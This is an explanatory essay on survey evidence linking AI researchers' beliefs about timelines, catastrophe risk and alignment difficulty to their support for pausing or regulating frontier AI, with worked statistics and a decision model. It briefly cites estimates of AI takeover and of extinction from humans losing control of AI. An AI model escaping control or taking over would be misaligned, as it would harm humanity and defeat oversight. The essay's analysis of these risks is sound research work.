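# How AI Researchers' Beliefs About AI Relate to the Policies They Support: The Survey Evidence

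## Beliefs, policy preferences and how surveys connect them

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what companies and governments should do with it. Some want to slow or halt work on the most advanced systems, known as frontier AI, and some want stricter regulation. Others want faster progress, or want companies to publish their models for anyone to use. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

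Two researchers may disagree about a pause in AI development because they disagree about the facts. For example, one might expect AI to match people at most tasks within five years and see a 20% chance of catastrophe, while the other expects neither in her lifetime. Better evidence about AI could then bring them closer to agreement. But two people can share a forecast and disagree about policy because they weigh the benefits of AI differently, disagree about whether governments could enforce a pause, or have different risk thresholds (the probability of catastrophe above which a person would support a restriction). Surveys can help separate these explanations if the same people were asked about both their beliefs and their policy preferences, and if someone published how their answers were related. Few surveys have asked the same people about both, and the relationship has been published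 for even fewer.

### Empirical beliefs

An empirical belief is a respondent's view of what is or will be true. Surveys of AI experts mostly cover beliefs about timing, danger and technical difficulty.

A timeline is the year by which a respondent thinks there is a given chance, usually 50%, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a similar milestone will exist. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, though definitions vary. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half of their respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second, so a single timeline answer is quite noisy.

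A risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability a respondent gives to a catastrophe from AI. Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that such questions hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion among researchers. They preferred agree-or-disagree statements and open questions.

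Alignment difficulty is how hard a respondent thinks it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Grace and colleagues summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced system will give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want, then asked respondents how hard this problem is compared with other problems in AI.

### Policy preferences

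A policy preference is a view of what someone should do. The broadest is preferred pace, which is how fast a respondent wants AI development to go, from stopping to as fast as possible. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", with five options from much slower to much faster. They told respondents to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the worry that rivals would get ahead, a common reason for opposing a slowdown. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether respondents agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offered four positions on when to build AGI, from never to as fast as possible. These questions differ enough that one researcher could sincerely give answers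 that look inconsistent.

A pause is a halt to some kind of development, usually for a set time or until some condition holds. Pollsters often bundle it with other measures. Common Dreams reported that the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely US voters about a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently prohibit superintelligent programs, so voters who wanted only one of these measures had to accept or reject both. Wanting slower development also doesn't imply wanting a halt. In the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

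Questions about regulation range from general to specific. YouGov asked the British public about stricter government regulation of how companies test AI. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, asked experts in its *New Survey* to rate 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. A person can think a lab should do something and still oppose a law requiring it.

Open release means giving everyone access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training and needs to run) or to research that a developer would otherwise withhold. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether "Advanced AI models should be open-source" but did not define "open-source". Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used a six-point scale and asked separately about methods, results, code, training data and the trained model. Their questions can identify a researcher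 who wants every method published but would keep some models private.

Some survey items appear to measure beliefs but actually measure preferences. When researchers say that society should give AI safety research a higher priority, they are expressing a view about how to spend effort. Commentators often read this answer as a sign of fear, but a respondent could give it while thinking catastrophe very unlikely. A link between this answer and support for another safety measure is therefore a link between two preferences, and is not evidence about the effect of factual beliefs.

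### Who answers the surveys

The largest samples come from researchers who have published machine learning papers. They know the technology well, but most have no special training in forecasting or policy. Where survey teams recruit also affects which researchers they reach. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and Zhang and colleagues warn that sampling from top conferences may underrepresent industry researchers who work on products.

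AI safety staff work on reducing the risks of AI, and many took the job because they already thought the risks serious. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry respondents 3.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the 111 respondents, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is unsurprising. Employees of AI companies may know about unreleased systems, but they may also have salaries and shares that depend on continued development.

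Forecasters have a record of predicting events, whatever their subject. Superforecasters are the best performers in forecasting tournaments. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* combines high-performing forecasters with AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Such panels mostly report beliefs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, panellists estimated the chance of catastrophe under slow and under rapid progress. Someone who thinks rapid progress is more dangerous may still want it for its benefits.

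Answers from one of these populations cannot be substituted for answers from another, because average beliefs differ and the link between beliefs and preferences may differ too. If nearly everyone in a safety organisation gives a high risk estimate, the estimates vary little, so their correlation with policy views there may be small even if risk estimates matter a great deal to policy views across the field. Response rates were also low, at 15% for Grace and colleagues and 7.6% for O'Donovan and colleagues. If people with a consistent outlook, whether alarmed or relaxed, are more likely to reply than people with mixed views, the survey will exaggerate how strongly beliefs and preferences are related.

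### Correlation and variance explained

The table below shows an invented survey of ten researchers. Each gives a risk estimate and rates their support for a pause from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), with scores below 5 meaning opposition. Each of the three right-hand columns assigns the same ten support scores to the researchers in a different order.

| Researcher | Risk estimate | Support, weak link | Support, moderate link | Support, strong link |
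|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5% | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| E | 15% | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| F | 15% | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| G | 20% | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| H | 20% | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| I | 25% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| J | 25% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Correlation (r) | | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Variance explained (R²) | | 6% | 25% | 81% |

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two answers move together across respondents. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. To calculate it, take each person's distance from the average on both questions and multiply the two distances. The product is positive when a person is above average on both or below average on both. Then add up the products and divide by a number that removes the units:

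r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x is the risk estimate, which averages 15, and y is support, which averages 4. In the moderate column, the products of the x and y distances from their averages add up to 100, and the squared distances add up to 500 for risk and 80 for support, so r = 100 / √(500 × 80) = 0.5.

Regression fits a line for predicting one answer from another. For the moderate column, the best-fitting line is support = 1 + 0.2 × risk estimate, so a researcher whose estimate is ten percentage points higher will, on average, score two points higher on support. The line predicts a score of 4 for both E and F, who each gave 15%, but E scored 0 and F scored 8.

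Variance explained, or R², is the share of the squared prediction error that the line removes. Without the risk estimates, the best guess for everybody is the average score of 4, and the squared errors of that guess add up to 80. With the line, they add up to 60, so R² is 20 out of 80, or 25%. In a linear model with one predictor, R² is r squared, so doubling r from 0.25 to 0.5 quadruples the variance explained, from about 6% to 25%. The typical error in predicting one person's policy view shrinks by only about 3% at r = 0.25 and about 13% at r = 0.5.

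A correlation of 0.25 can still mean a visible gap in support for a policy between the most and least worried groups in a profession, which may be what a policymaker needs to know. But it is a poor basis for guessing what a particular researcher thinks.

A regression can also include several predictors, such as risk estimate, timeline and type of employer. R² then measures how much of the variation they explain together. When predictors are correlated, as risk estimate and timeline will be if people who expect AGI soon also expect more danger, there is no single correct way to divide the explained variation among them.

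A survey reaches only some of the people it is about, so every correlation needs a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. For a correlation of r = 0.5 and ten respondents, the usual interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, which is too wide to be much use. With 100 respondents it runs from 0.34 to 0.63, and with 1,000 from 0.45 to 0.55. The interval accounts only for random variation between samples, so it does not correct for people who declined to reply.

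Researchers call a result statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. In a big sample, even a very weak correlation can be significant. With the 4,260 respondents O'Donovan and colleagues analysed, a correlation of about 0.03 would pass the usual test but explain less than 0.1% of the variance.

### Three grades of evidence

Published findings about beliefs and policy views come in three grades, and writers often treat the weakest as if it were the strongest.

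The weakest is a pair of percentages from the same survey. In the strong-link column of the table, eight of the ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and six oppose a pause. The correlation is 0.9, and the four who support a pause are the four with the highest risk estimates, but someone who saw only the two percentages might conclude that fear of AI has little to do with policy. The percentages are the same in all three columns, while the variance explained goes from 6% to 81%. Percentages describe how high or low the answers are overall, whereas correlation depends on who gave which answer. If all ten researchers lowered their support by the same amount, the majority against a pause would grow but the correlation would not change.

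Readers can make the same mistake with real surveys. Grace and colleagues found that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and that 35% preferred slower progress. These figures alone don't show how far the two groups overlap. Anywhere from none to all of the people who preferred slower progress could be among the worried 38%. Grace and colleagues also put many of their questions only to random subsets of respondents, so for some pairs of questions nobody answered both.

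A difference between groups is better evidence. Researchers may compare safety staff with engineers or, as Field did, people who want AGI soon with people who never want it. Field's respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 on the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, against 1.8 for those who would never build it. Such a gap shows that a belief and a preference are related, but averages don't show how much people within each group disagree. In the moderate column of the table, average support for a pause on a ten-point scale is 1 for the two researchers who gave 5% and 7 for the two who gave 25%, even though risk estimates explain only a quarter of the variance in the data. The correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.71 when it is calculated from the averages at each risk level.

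Combining professions can also produce a correlation between risk estimates and policy support that doesn't exist within any one of them. Suppose four safety researchers estimate the risk at 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, and score their support for a pause at 6, 8, 6 and 8, respectively. Four engineers give estimates of 5%, 5%, 15% and 15% and scores of 2, 4, 2 and 4. Within each profession the correlation is zero, so a person's risk estimate doesn't help predict their support. Across all eight people, it is 0.74. Risk estimates might still explain the gap in support between the professions, if they led people into those professions. But the gap could equally come from other differences between the two workplaces, such as pay, friends or politics.

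The strongest of the three grades is an association across individuals, meaning a correlation or regression that uses each person's answers to both questions. Ideally, it is reported with the size of the link, a confidence interval and separate results for each profession. A cross-tabulation, which splits respondents by their answer to one question and compares their answers to another, is nearly as strong. It also connects answers from the same people, but papers often report only that the difference is significant, not how much of the variation it accounts for.

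Even a good individual-level correlation can lead readers to underestimate or overestimate how much beliefs affect policy preferences. Noisy questions make the correlation too small. Suppose the true correlation between risk estimates and support for a pause is 0.5, but people asked either question twice give answers that correlate at only 0.7. The measured correlation will then be about 0.35, and the apparent variance explained will fall from 25% to 12%. A high correlation, however, does not prove that beliefs drive preferences. One researcher may favour a pause because she fears catastrophe, while another may find alarming forecasts more convincing because he already dislikes AI companies. Both would add to the same correlation. Finding out which is more common requires an experiment that changes people's beliefs and tests whether their policy views change too.

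## Why the same risk estimate can support different policies

A simple model of one person's decision can show why people with the same risk estimate disagree about a pause, and how strong a link surveys should expect to find. In the model, a person supports a pause in AI development if the loss they expect it to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × e × L > C

The risk estimate, p, is the chance of catastrophe if development continues without a pause, and e is the share of that risk the pause would remove. L is the loss from a catastrophe. C is the cost of pausing, including the benefits of AI that people would get later or not at all. Dividing both sides by e × L gives the person's risk threshold, p*:

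p* = C / (e × L)

As long as e is positive, the person supports the pause if p is above p*.

People who argue about AI policy often cite a risk of about 10%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes critics who ask whether it would be irresponsible to take a 1-in-10 chance of annihilating humanity. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

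Suppose two hypothetical researchers, Ana and Ben, both estimate the risk at 10%, and L is 100 units. Ana thinks a pause would halve the risk but cause a loss of 1 unit. She expects it to prevent 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units of loss, so she supports it. Her threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%. Ben thinks the pause would remove only a tenth of the risk and cause a loss of 2 units. He expects it to prevent 1 unit of loss, so he opposes it. His threshold is 20%.

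Ana and Ben disagree partly about an empirical question, which is how much of the risk the pause would remove (e). If a survey asked only for their risk estimates and policy views, it would miss this, and their disagreement might seem to have nothing to do with facts. If Ben came to agree that the pause would remove half of the risk, his threshold would fall to 4% and he would support it, even though his estimate of its cost would still be twice Ana's.

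Readers can easily mistake the level of risk someone would accept for their estimate of the risk. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled writing that he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this as his estimate. He then estimated the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and also put it at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured continuing with extreme caution.

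Surveys usually ask for the overall chance of catastrophe, which isn't quite p. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. A respondent who expects governments to impose a pause may give a low overall estimate for that reason and still strongly support the pause.

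### How much risk a pause would remove

Published figures for e, the share of the risk that a policy removes, range from more than half to below zero, which means the policy adds risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives an illustrative 75% chance of AI takeover if development runs at full speed and about 40% if independent assessors enforce a limit on risk. The limit would remove 35 of the 75 percentage points, so e is about 0.47.

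In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan built a mathematical model around these judgments. In it, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI models more capable and doing safety research. The monthly risk of catastrophe rises as AI models become more capable and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A pause therefore adds months in which existing models might cause a catastrophe, but gives researchers time to make later models safer. Whether a pause reduces the overall risk depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

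The table below converts some of these results into values of e. All start from a 75% risk at full speed.

| Measure | Productivity of safety research | Risk with the measure | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit on risk (AI Futures Project) | Authors' illustration | 40% | 0.47 |
| 12-month pause at the start, with freed computing power going to safety (Gan) | Fitted to the AI Futures Project's figures | 15% | 0.80 |
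| 12-month pause at the start (Gan) | Zero | 70% | 0.06 |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety (Gan) | Zero | 80% | −0.07 |
| Companies may use only older models for AI research (Gan) | Zero | 92% | −0.22 |

The pause in the third row helps slightly even though safety research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company passes through the most dangerous stages faster afterward. When e is negative, no risk estimate is high enough to justify the measure, and a higher estimate strengthens the case against it.

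Beliefs about rivals can also change the sign of e. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example with two countries, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. For someone who expects the rival to race, restraint raises the risk from 50% to 60%, so e is −0.2. For someone who expects the rival to hold back too, restraint cuts the risk from 50% to 10%, so e is 0.8. Carlsmith concludes that each side may want to go slowly if the other does and to race if the other races.

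Support for a pause therefore also depends on its form. In the informal online *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, members of the rationalist community, many of whom worry about AI risk, gave their strongest support to an immediate global pause and almost none to a pause by one country. Only about 30 people voted, and they chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence of how common these views are. Anthropic's proposal for a pause has a similar condition. According to Fudan University's account of the proposal, one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less because its competitors would move ahead.

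A pause might also collapse. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a pause that held would remove 70% of the risk, and that one that collapsed would increase the risk by 10%. Ana thinks it has a 75% chance of holding, so for her e = 0.75 × 0.7 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.5. Ben gives it a 25% chance, so for him e = 0.25 × 0.7 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.1. These values put them on opposite sides in the earlier example. They could agree completely about the technology and still disagree about a pause because Ana trusts governments more.

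### What a pause would cost

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligent AI might prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. This figure allows a rough estimate of C. About 62 million people, or 0.76% of the world's population, would die during a one-year pause. If AI would otherwise have prevented all of these deaths, and if a catastrophe would kill everyone alive, then C/L is 0.0076. The threshold is then about 1.5% for someone who thinks the pause would remove half of the risk, and about 15% for someone who thinks it would remove a twentieth. Both thresholds would be lower if AI took years to produce the cures.

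In his simplest model, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years if the launch succeeds. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where p is the risk, which is true for any risk below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%. When Bostrom allows for delay, he often favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so he might answer survey questions about pausing now and pausing later differently. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's case for acceleration abhorrent and writes that it shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

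These calculations count only people alive today. For someone who also counts future generations, L may be so large that any realistic C is tiny beside it. The threshold then falls almost to zero, and their view of a pause depends mainly on whether they think e is positive. According to *The standard case for delaying AI*, this is how the usual moral argument for delay works, in which longer waits for medical advances count as negligible compared with the long-term future.

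How people value extra wealth affects the threshold too. In a 2023 draft of *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Society should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 10% gain then no longer outweighs the 1% chance of losing everything. Jones estimates that the ratio in the United States is currently about six.

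The ratio rises as people get richer, at a rate that depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value to them. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption, society should continue for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33%. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, under which extra wealth loses its value faster, it should stop after four and a half years and accept a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it should stop immediately under either assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that a planner tolerates very little extinction risk when extra consumption loses its value quickly, however much AI speeds up growth. The planner tolerates more risk if the value falls slowly, and the amount depends heavily on the growth expected from AI.

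### How strong the link should be

The model predicts that support for a pause will be stronger the further a person's risk estimate is above their threshold. A ratio is a reasonable way to measure this distance. Someone with an estimate of 20% and a threshold of 10% then has the same margin as someone with an estimate of 2% and a threshold of 1%. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a subtraction:

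strength of support = log p − log p*

Suppose that log p and log p* vary independently across respondents. The variance of support is then the sum of their variances, and the covariance between log p and support is simply the variance of log p. Squaring that covariance and dividing by the variances of log p and of support gives the variance explained:

R² = var(log p) / [var(log p) + var(log p*)]

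If risk estimates and thresholds have the same standard deviation, R² is 50% and r is 0.71. If thresholds have twice the standard deviation, they have four times the variance, so R² is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and r is 0.45. Thresholds could easily vary more than risk estimates, because they combine beliefs about e with judgments about L and C. Everyone in this model acts exactly on their own estimates, so even an R² of 20% would not mean that researchers ignore risk when they think about policy.

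It is a strong assumption that people's risk estimates and thresholds are independent. When the spreads are equal, a correlation of ρ between log p and log p* changes the variance explained (R²) to (1 − ρ)/2. If people with higher risk estimates tend to have lower thresholds, with ρ = −0.5, R² rises to 75%. This might happen because people who distrust AI companies expect both more danger and fewer benefits. If the most worried people tend to have higher thresholds because they think a pause would fail, with ρ = 0.5, R² falls to 25%.

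### How measurement error hides the link

Noisy answers make the measured link weaker still. How much weaker depends on each question's reliability, which is the share of the variance in its answers that reflects stable differences between people. If the noise in the two questions is unrelated:

measured r = true r × √(reliability of first question × reliability of second question)

If both questions have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.71 appears as about 0.50, and the variance explained falls from 50% to about 25%. Asking for support as yes or no loses more information. If half of the respondents say yes and the underlying answers follow normal distributions, the correlation shrinks by a further 20%.

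| Measurement | r and R² if thresholds are as spread out as risk estimates | r and R² if thresholds have twice the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.71, 50% | 0.45, 20% |
| Reliability of 0.7 on both questions | 0.50, 25% | 0.31, 10% |
| The same, with support recorded as yes or no | 0.39, 16% | 0.25, 6% |

A survey team can correct for noise if it asks some people the same questions twice. Without repeated answers, a reliability of 0.7 is only an assumption. Some errors raise the correlation. A respondent who has just read an alarming article may give a higher risk estimate and support a pause more strongly that day than a month later.

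### Why timelines could point either way

A short timeline leaves less time for safety research, which raises p. It may also raise e if research becomes more useful once the most important systems exist. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. But a short timeline can lower e, because governments have less time to agree on a pause and enforce it. It can also raise C, because a pause would delay benefits that are nearly here or give up a lead over a rival when the lead matters most.

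Axios reported opposite reactions to the same burst of AI progress. OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave the speed of recent progress as a reason to slow down.

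People who believe that powerful AI is inevitable can also support different policies. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, and proposes a delay until 2040. Someone else who thinks superintelligence is inevitable might conclude that their own country should build it first.

These effects can cancel out. Suppose a researcher who expects AGI in three years gives p = 15% and e = 0.2, while one who expects it in 20 years gives p = 5% and e = 0.6. Both think a pause would remove three percentage points of risk, so if they also agree on L and C, they will have the same policy view. Effects can also cancel across a sample. If short timelines are associated with support for a pause among people who expect rivals to cooperate, and equally strongly with opposition among people who expect rivals to race, the overall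 correlation could be zero even though timelines affect everyone's view.

### Why alignment difficulty could point either way

If alignment is easy, there is little risk for a pause to remove. If it is moderately hard, a pause may buy the time researchers need. If it is extremely hard, the risk is high but a short pause may achieve almost nothing. Suppose three researchers all think a pause would cost 3% of the loss from a catastrophe:

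| View of alignment | p | e | Risk removed (p × e) | Supports the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 0.9 | 1.8% | No |
| Moderately hard | 20% | 0.5 | 10% | Yes |
| Extremely hard | 80% | 0.02 | 1.6% | No |

Alignment difficulty clearly matters here, but the relationship rises and then falls, so it would not show up in a correlation. Bostrom's calculations have a similar shape, with the longest delays worthwhile at intermediate rates of safety progress and earlier launches better when progress is very fast or very slow. The exception is when the starting risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress, in which case the best choice in his model is never to launch.

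In Gan's model, a pause can be too short to meet a given limit on monthly risk. To meet that limit, safety researchers must halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes about three months, and all of them take roughly 17. The whole of development must fit within 30 months, before a rival could catch up. If safety research is half as productive, the halvings alone take about 34 months, and no policy can meet both the risk limit and the 30-month limit.

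Whether someone supports a pause should therefore depend on how long it would last. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard may see little point in a 12-month pause but support a ban that lasts until researchers solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Bostrom describes as extremely pessimistic about alignment, call for an indefinite global ban.

### What surveys would need to ask

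A survey can test the model only if it describes a specific pause and asks the same respondents about the beliefs behind their thresholds:

- How likely is a catastrophe if development continues, and how likely if this pause goes ahead? (The two answers give both p and e.)
- Would the pause last as long as planned, and could governments detect cheating?
- Would rival companies and countries also stop, or would they use the time to catch up?
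- Which benefits would the pause delay, by how long, and how much would that matter?
- How bad would a catastrophe be, including any loss to future generations?

Asking respondents directly for their risk threshold can replace several of these questions, but it can't show why people's thresholds differ.

The questions should also leave room for conditional support. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* on a statement whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Someone whose risk estimate is below their threshold today could sign it because they think the estimate may rise, but might still answer no to a question about pausing now.

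### Predictions the data can test

Among individual researchers, risk estimates should have a moderate positive correlation with support for a pause. With the spreads and reliabilities used here, risk estimates would explain about 6% to 25% of the variance in support. A much higher figure would suggest that more worried researchers also have lower thresholds for supporting a pause. A figure near zero could mean that thresholds vary far more than risk estimates, or that the most worried researchers expect a pause to fail.

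If the model is right, adding answers about whether a pause would hold, which benefits it would delay and what rivals would do should noticeably increase the variance explained. This is the most demanding test, because almost any correlation is compatible with the model if nobody measures the thresholds. If these answers add little even after correcting for noise, researchers are probably not weighing up policies as the model describes.

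Among people with the same risk estimate, support will probably be higher for a coordinated pause than for a unilateral one. Older respondents who think mainly about people alive today will probably be somewhat less willing to wait because, as Bostrom notes, they are more likely to die before the benefits arrive. Beliefs about timelines and alignment difficulty will probably correlate weakly or inconsistently with support overall, but more clearly among people who agree about what rivals would do and what a pause could achieve.

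Researchers may also choose a policy first and adjust their beliefs to fit it. In that case, opponents of a pause would tend to say that the risk is low, that a pause wouldn't work and that its costs would be high, even though these beliefs don't depend on one another. A survey that measured all three beliefs could show whether this pattern appears among people with the same job and similar technical knowledge.

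## What large surveys of machine learning researchers ask and report

More than half of the AI researchers in a survey that Sandle reported in early November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 35% of researchers preferred slower progress. Many researchers may have changed their minds, but the two questions were also different. The 2026 figure combines people who want to slow down with people who want to stop, and it covers only frontier development, which few companies do. The 2023 question covered all AI progress worldwide, and its slowest option was "much slower". A researcher who wants companies to stop building the largest models but would welcome faster progress in medical AI would be in the 2026 majority, yet might have chosen "somewhat faster" in 2023.

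Whether the 2026 survey shows that most of the profession now favors slowing down depends on who received it and who replied. A sample with many safety researchers could produce a majority for slowing down even if most other researchers disagreed. The figure also doesn't show why these researchers want to slow down. Sandle's headline mentions self-improving systems and catastrophic risk, but some respondents may be more worried about jobs or misinformation.

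### How the Expert Survey on Progress in AI works

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with many of the same questions each time. Grace and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation AI Impacts, describe the 2022 and 2023 waves. The journal version of their paper came out in October 2025, but its newest answers date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew (2025).

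For the 2023 wave, the organisers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They first offered $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. About 8% of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 replied.

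Most questions went to random subsets of respondents to keep the survey to about 16 minutes. The table shows how many people answered some of the main questions in 2023.

| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 1,714 | 50% chance by 2047 |
| When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 774 | 50% chance by 2116 |
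| How good or bad would such machines be for humanity in the long run? | 2,704 | Median of 5% for "extremely bad" |
| How likely are AI advances to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 1,321 | 47% gave at least a 10% chance |
| How likely is an inability to control AI to cause it? | 661 | 51% gave at least a 10% chance |
| How likely are AI advances to cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 41% gave at least a 10% chance |
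| How much should society prioritise AI safety research? | 1,329 | 70% wanted a higher priority |

### Timelines

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 50% chance within 20 years. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Their version of AGI, "high-level machine intelligence", is in the first row of the table. Its average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the 2022 wave, it reached 50% in 2060.

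When the organisers asked about occupations instead of tasks, the 50% date was about 70 years later. The two events are very similar, because an occupation consists of tasks, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. This is a serious problem for anyone relating timelines to policy views, because the same researcher might appear to expect AGI during her career or long after her death, depending on which question she was asked.

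Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected AGI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If researchers from different regions also differ in how much they trust governments or companies, a link between timelines and policy views could partly reflect where people come from.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' beliefs changed much more than their support for safety research did. The date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years closer, while their average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose only from 68% to 70%. If shorter timelines made researchers more worried, and worry made them want more safety research, we would expect the risk estimates to have risen and support to have grown more.

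This comparison is weak evidence against that assumption, because at least 2,040 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 wave had not answered in 2022. Even among those who answered twice, the people whose timelines became shorter might not be the ones whose risk estimates fell. The 2023 wave also covered four more venues, though this probably matters little, since researchers from the original two venues held similar opinions to the rest. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety also appeared between the waves and could have influenced the answers.

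### Risk estimates

Each respondent received only one of the three extinction questions. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person would not consider extinction from loss of control more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% was four percentage points higher for the question about loss of control. That gap is small enough to be chance, but respondents did not give lower estimates for the narrower question, which suggests that many gave rough impressions instead of adding up the ways a catastrophe could happen.

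The survey asked every respondent to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. A survey that asks only how optimistic people are would miss this combination. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll in which 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up. Some of those professors may also have thought the risk high enough to justify a pause.

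Respondents were told to answer the question about long-run effects assuming that AGI will exist at some point. A researcher who expects AGI in 2150 could therefore put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 30% and still not object to fast progress over the next five years. Another who expects AGI by 2030 could put it at 10% and want to slow down now. Such differences would weaken the correlation between researchers' risk estimates and the pace they prefer, even if their policy views followed from their beliefs.

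Dangers other than extinction could also lead someone to want slower progress. The organisers asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figures were 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening economic inequality. A survey that measured only extinction estimates would miss these worries, and its readers might wrongly conclude that beliefs about risk have little to do with policy views. The answers are hard to use as risk estimates, though, because a scenario can deserve concern for its likelihood or its severity, as Grace and colleagues point out.

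Commentators can make the same researchers seem alarmed or relaxed by choosing which answers to report. In another part of the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Preferred pace and support for safety research

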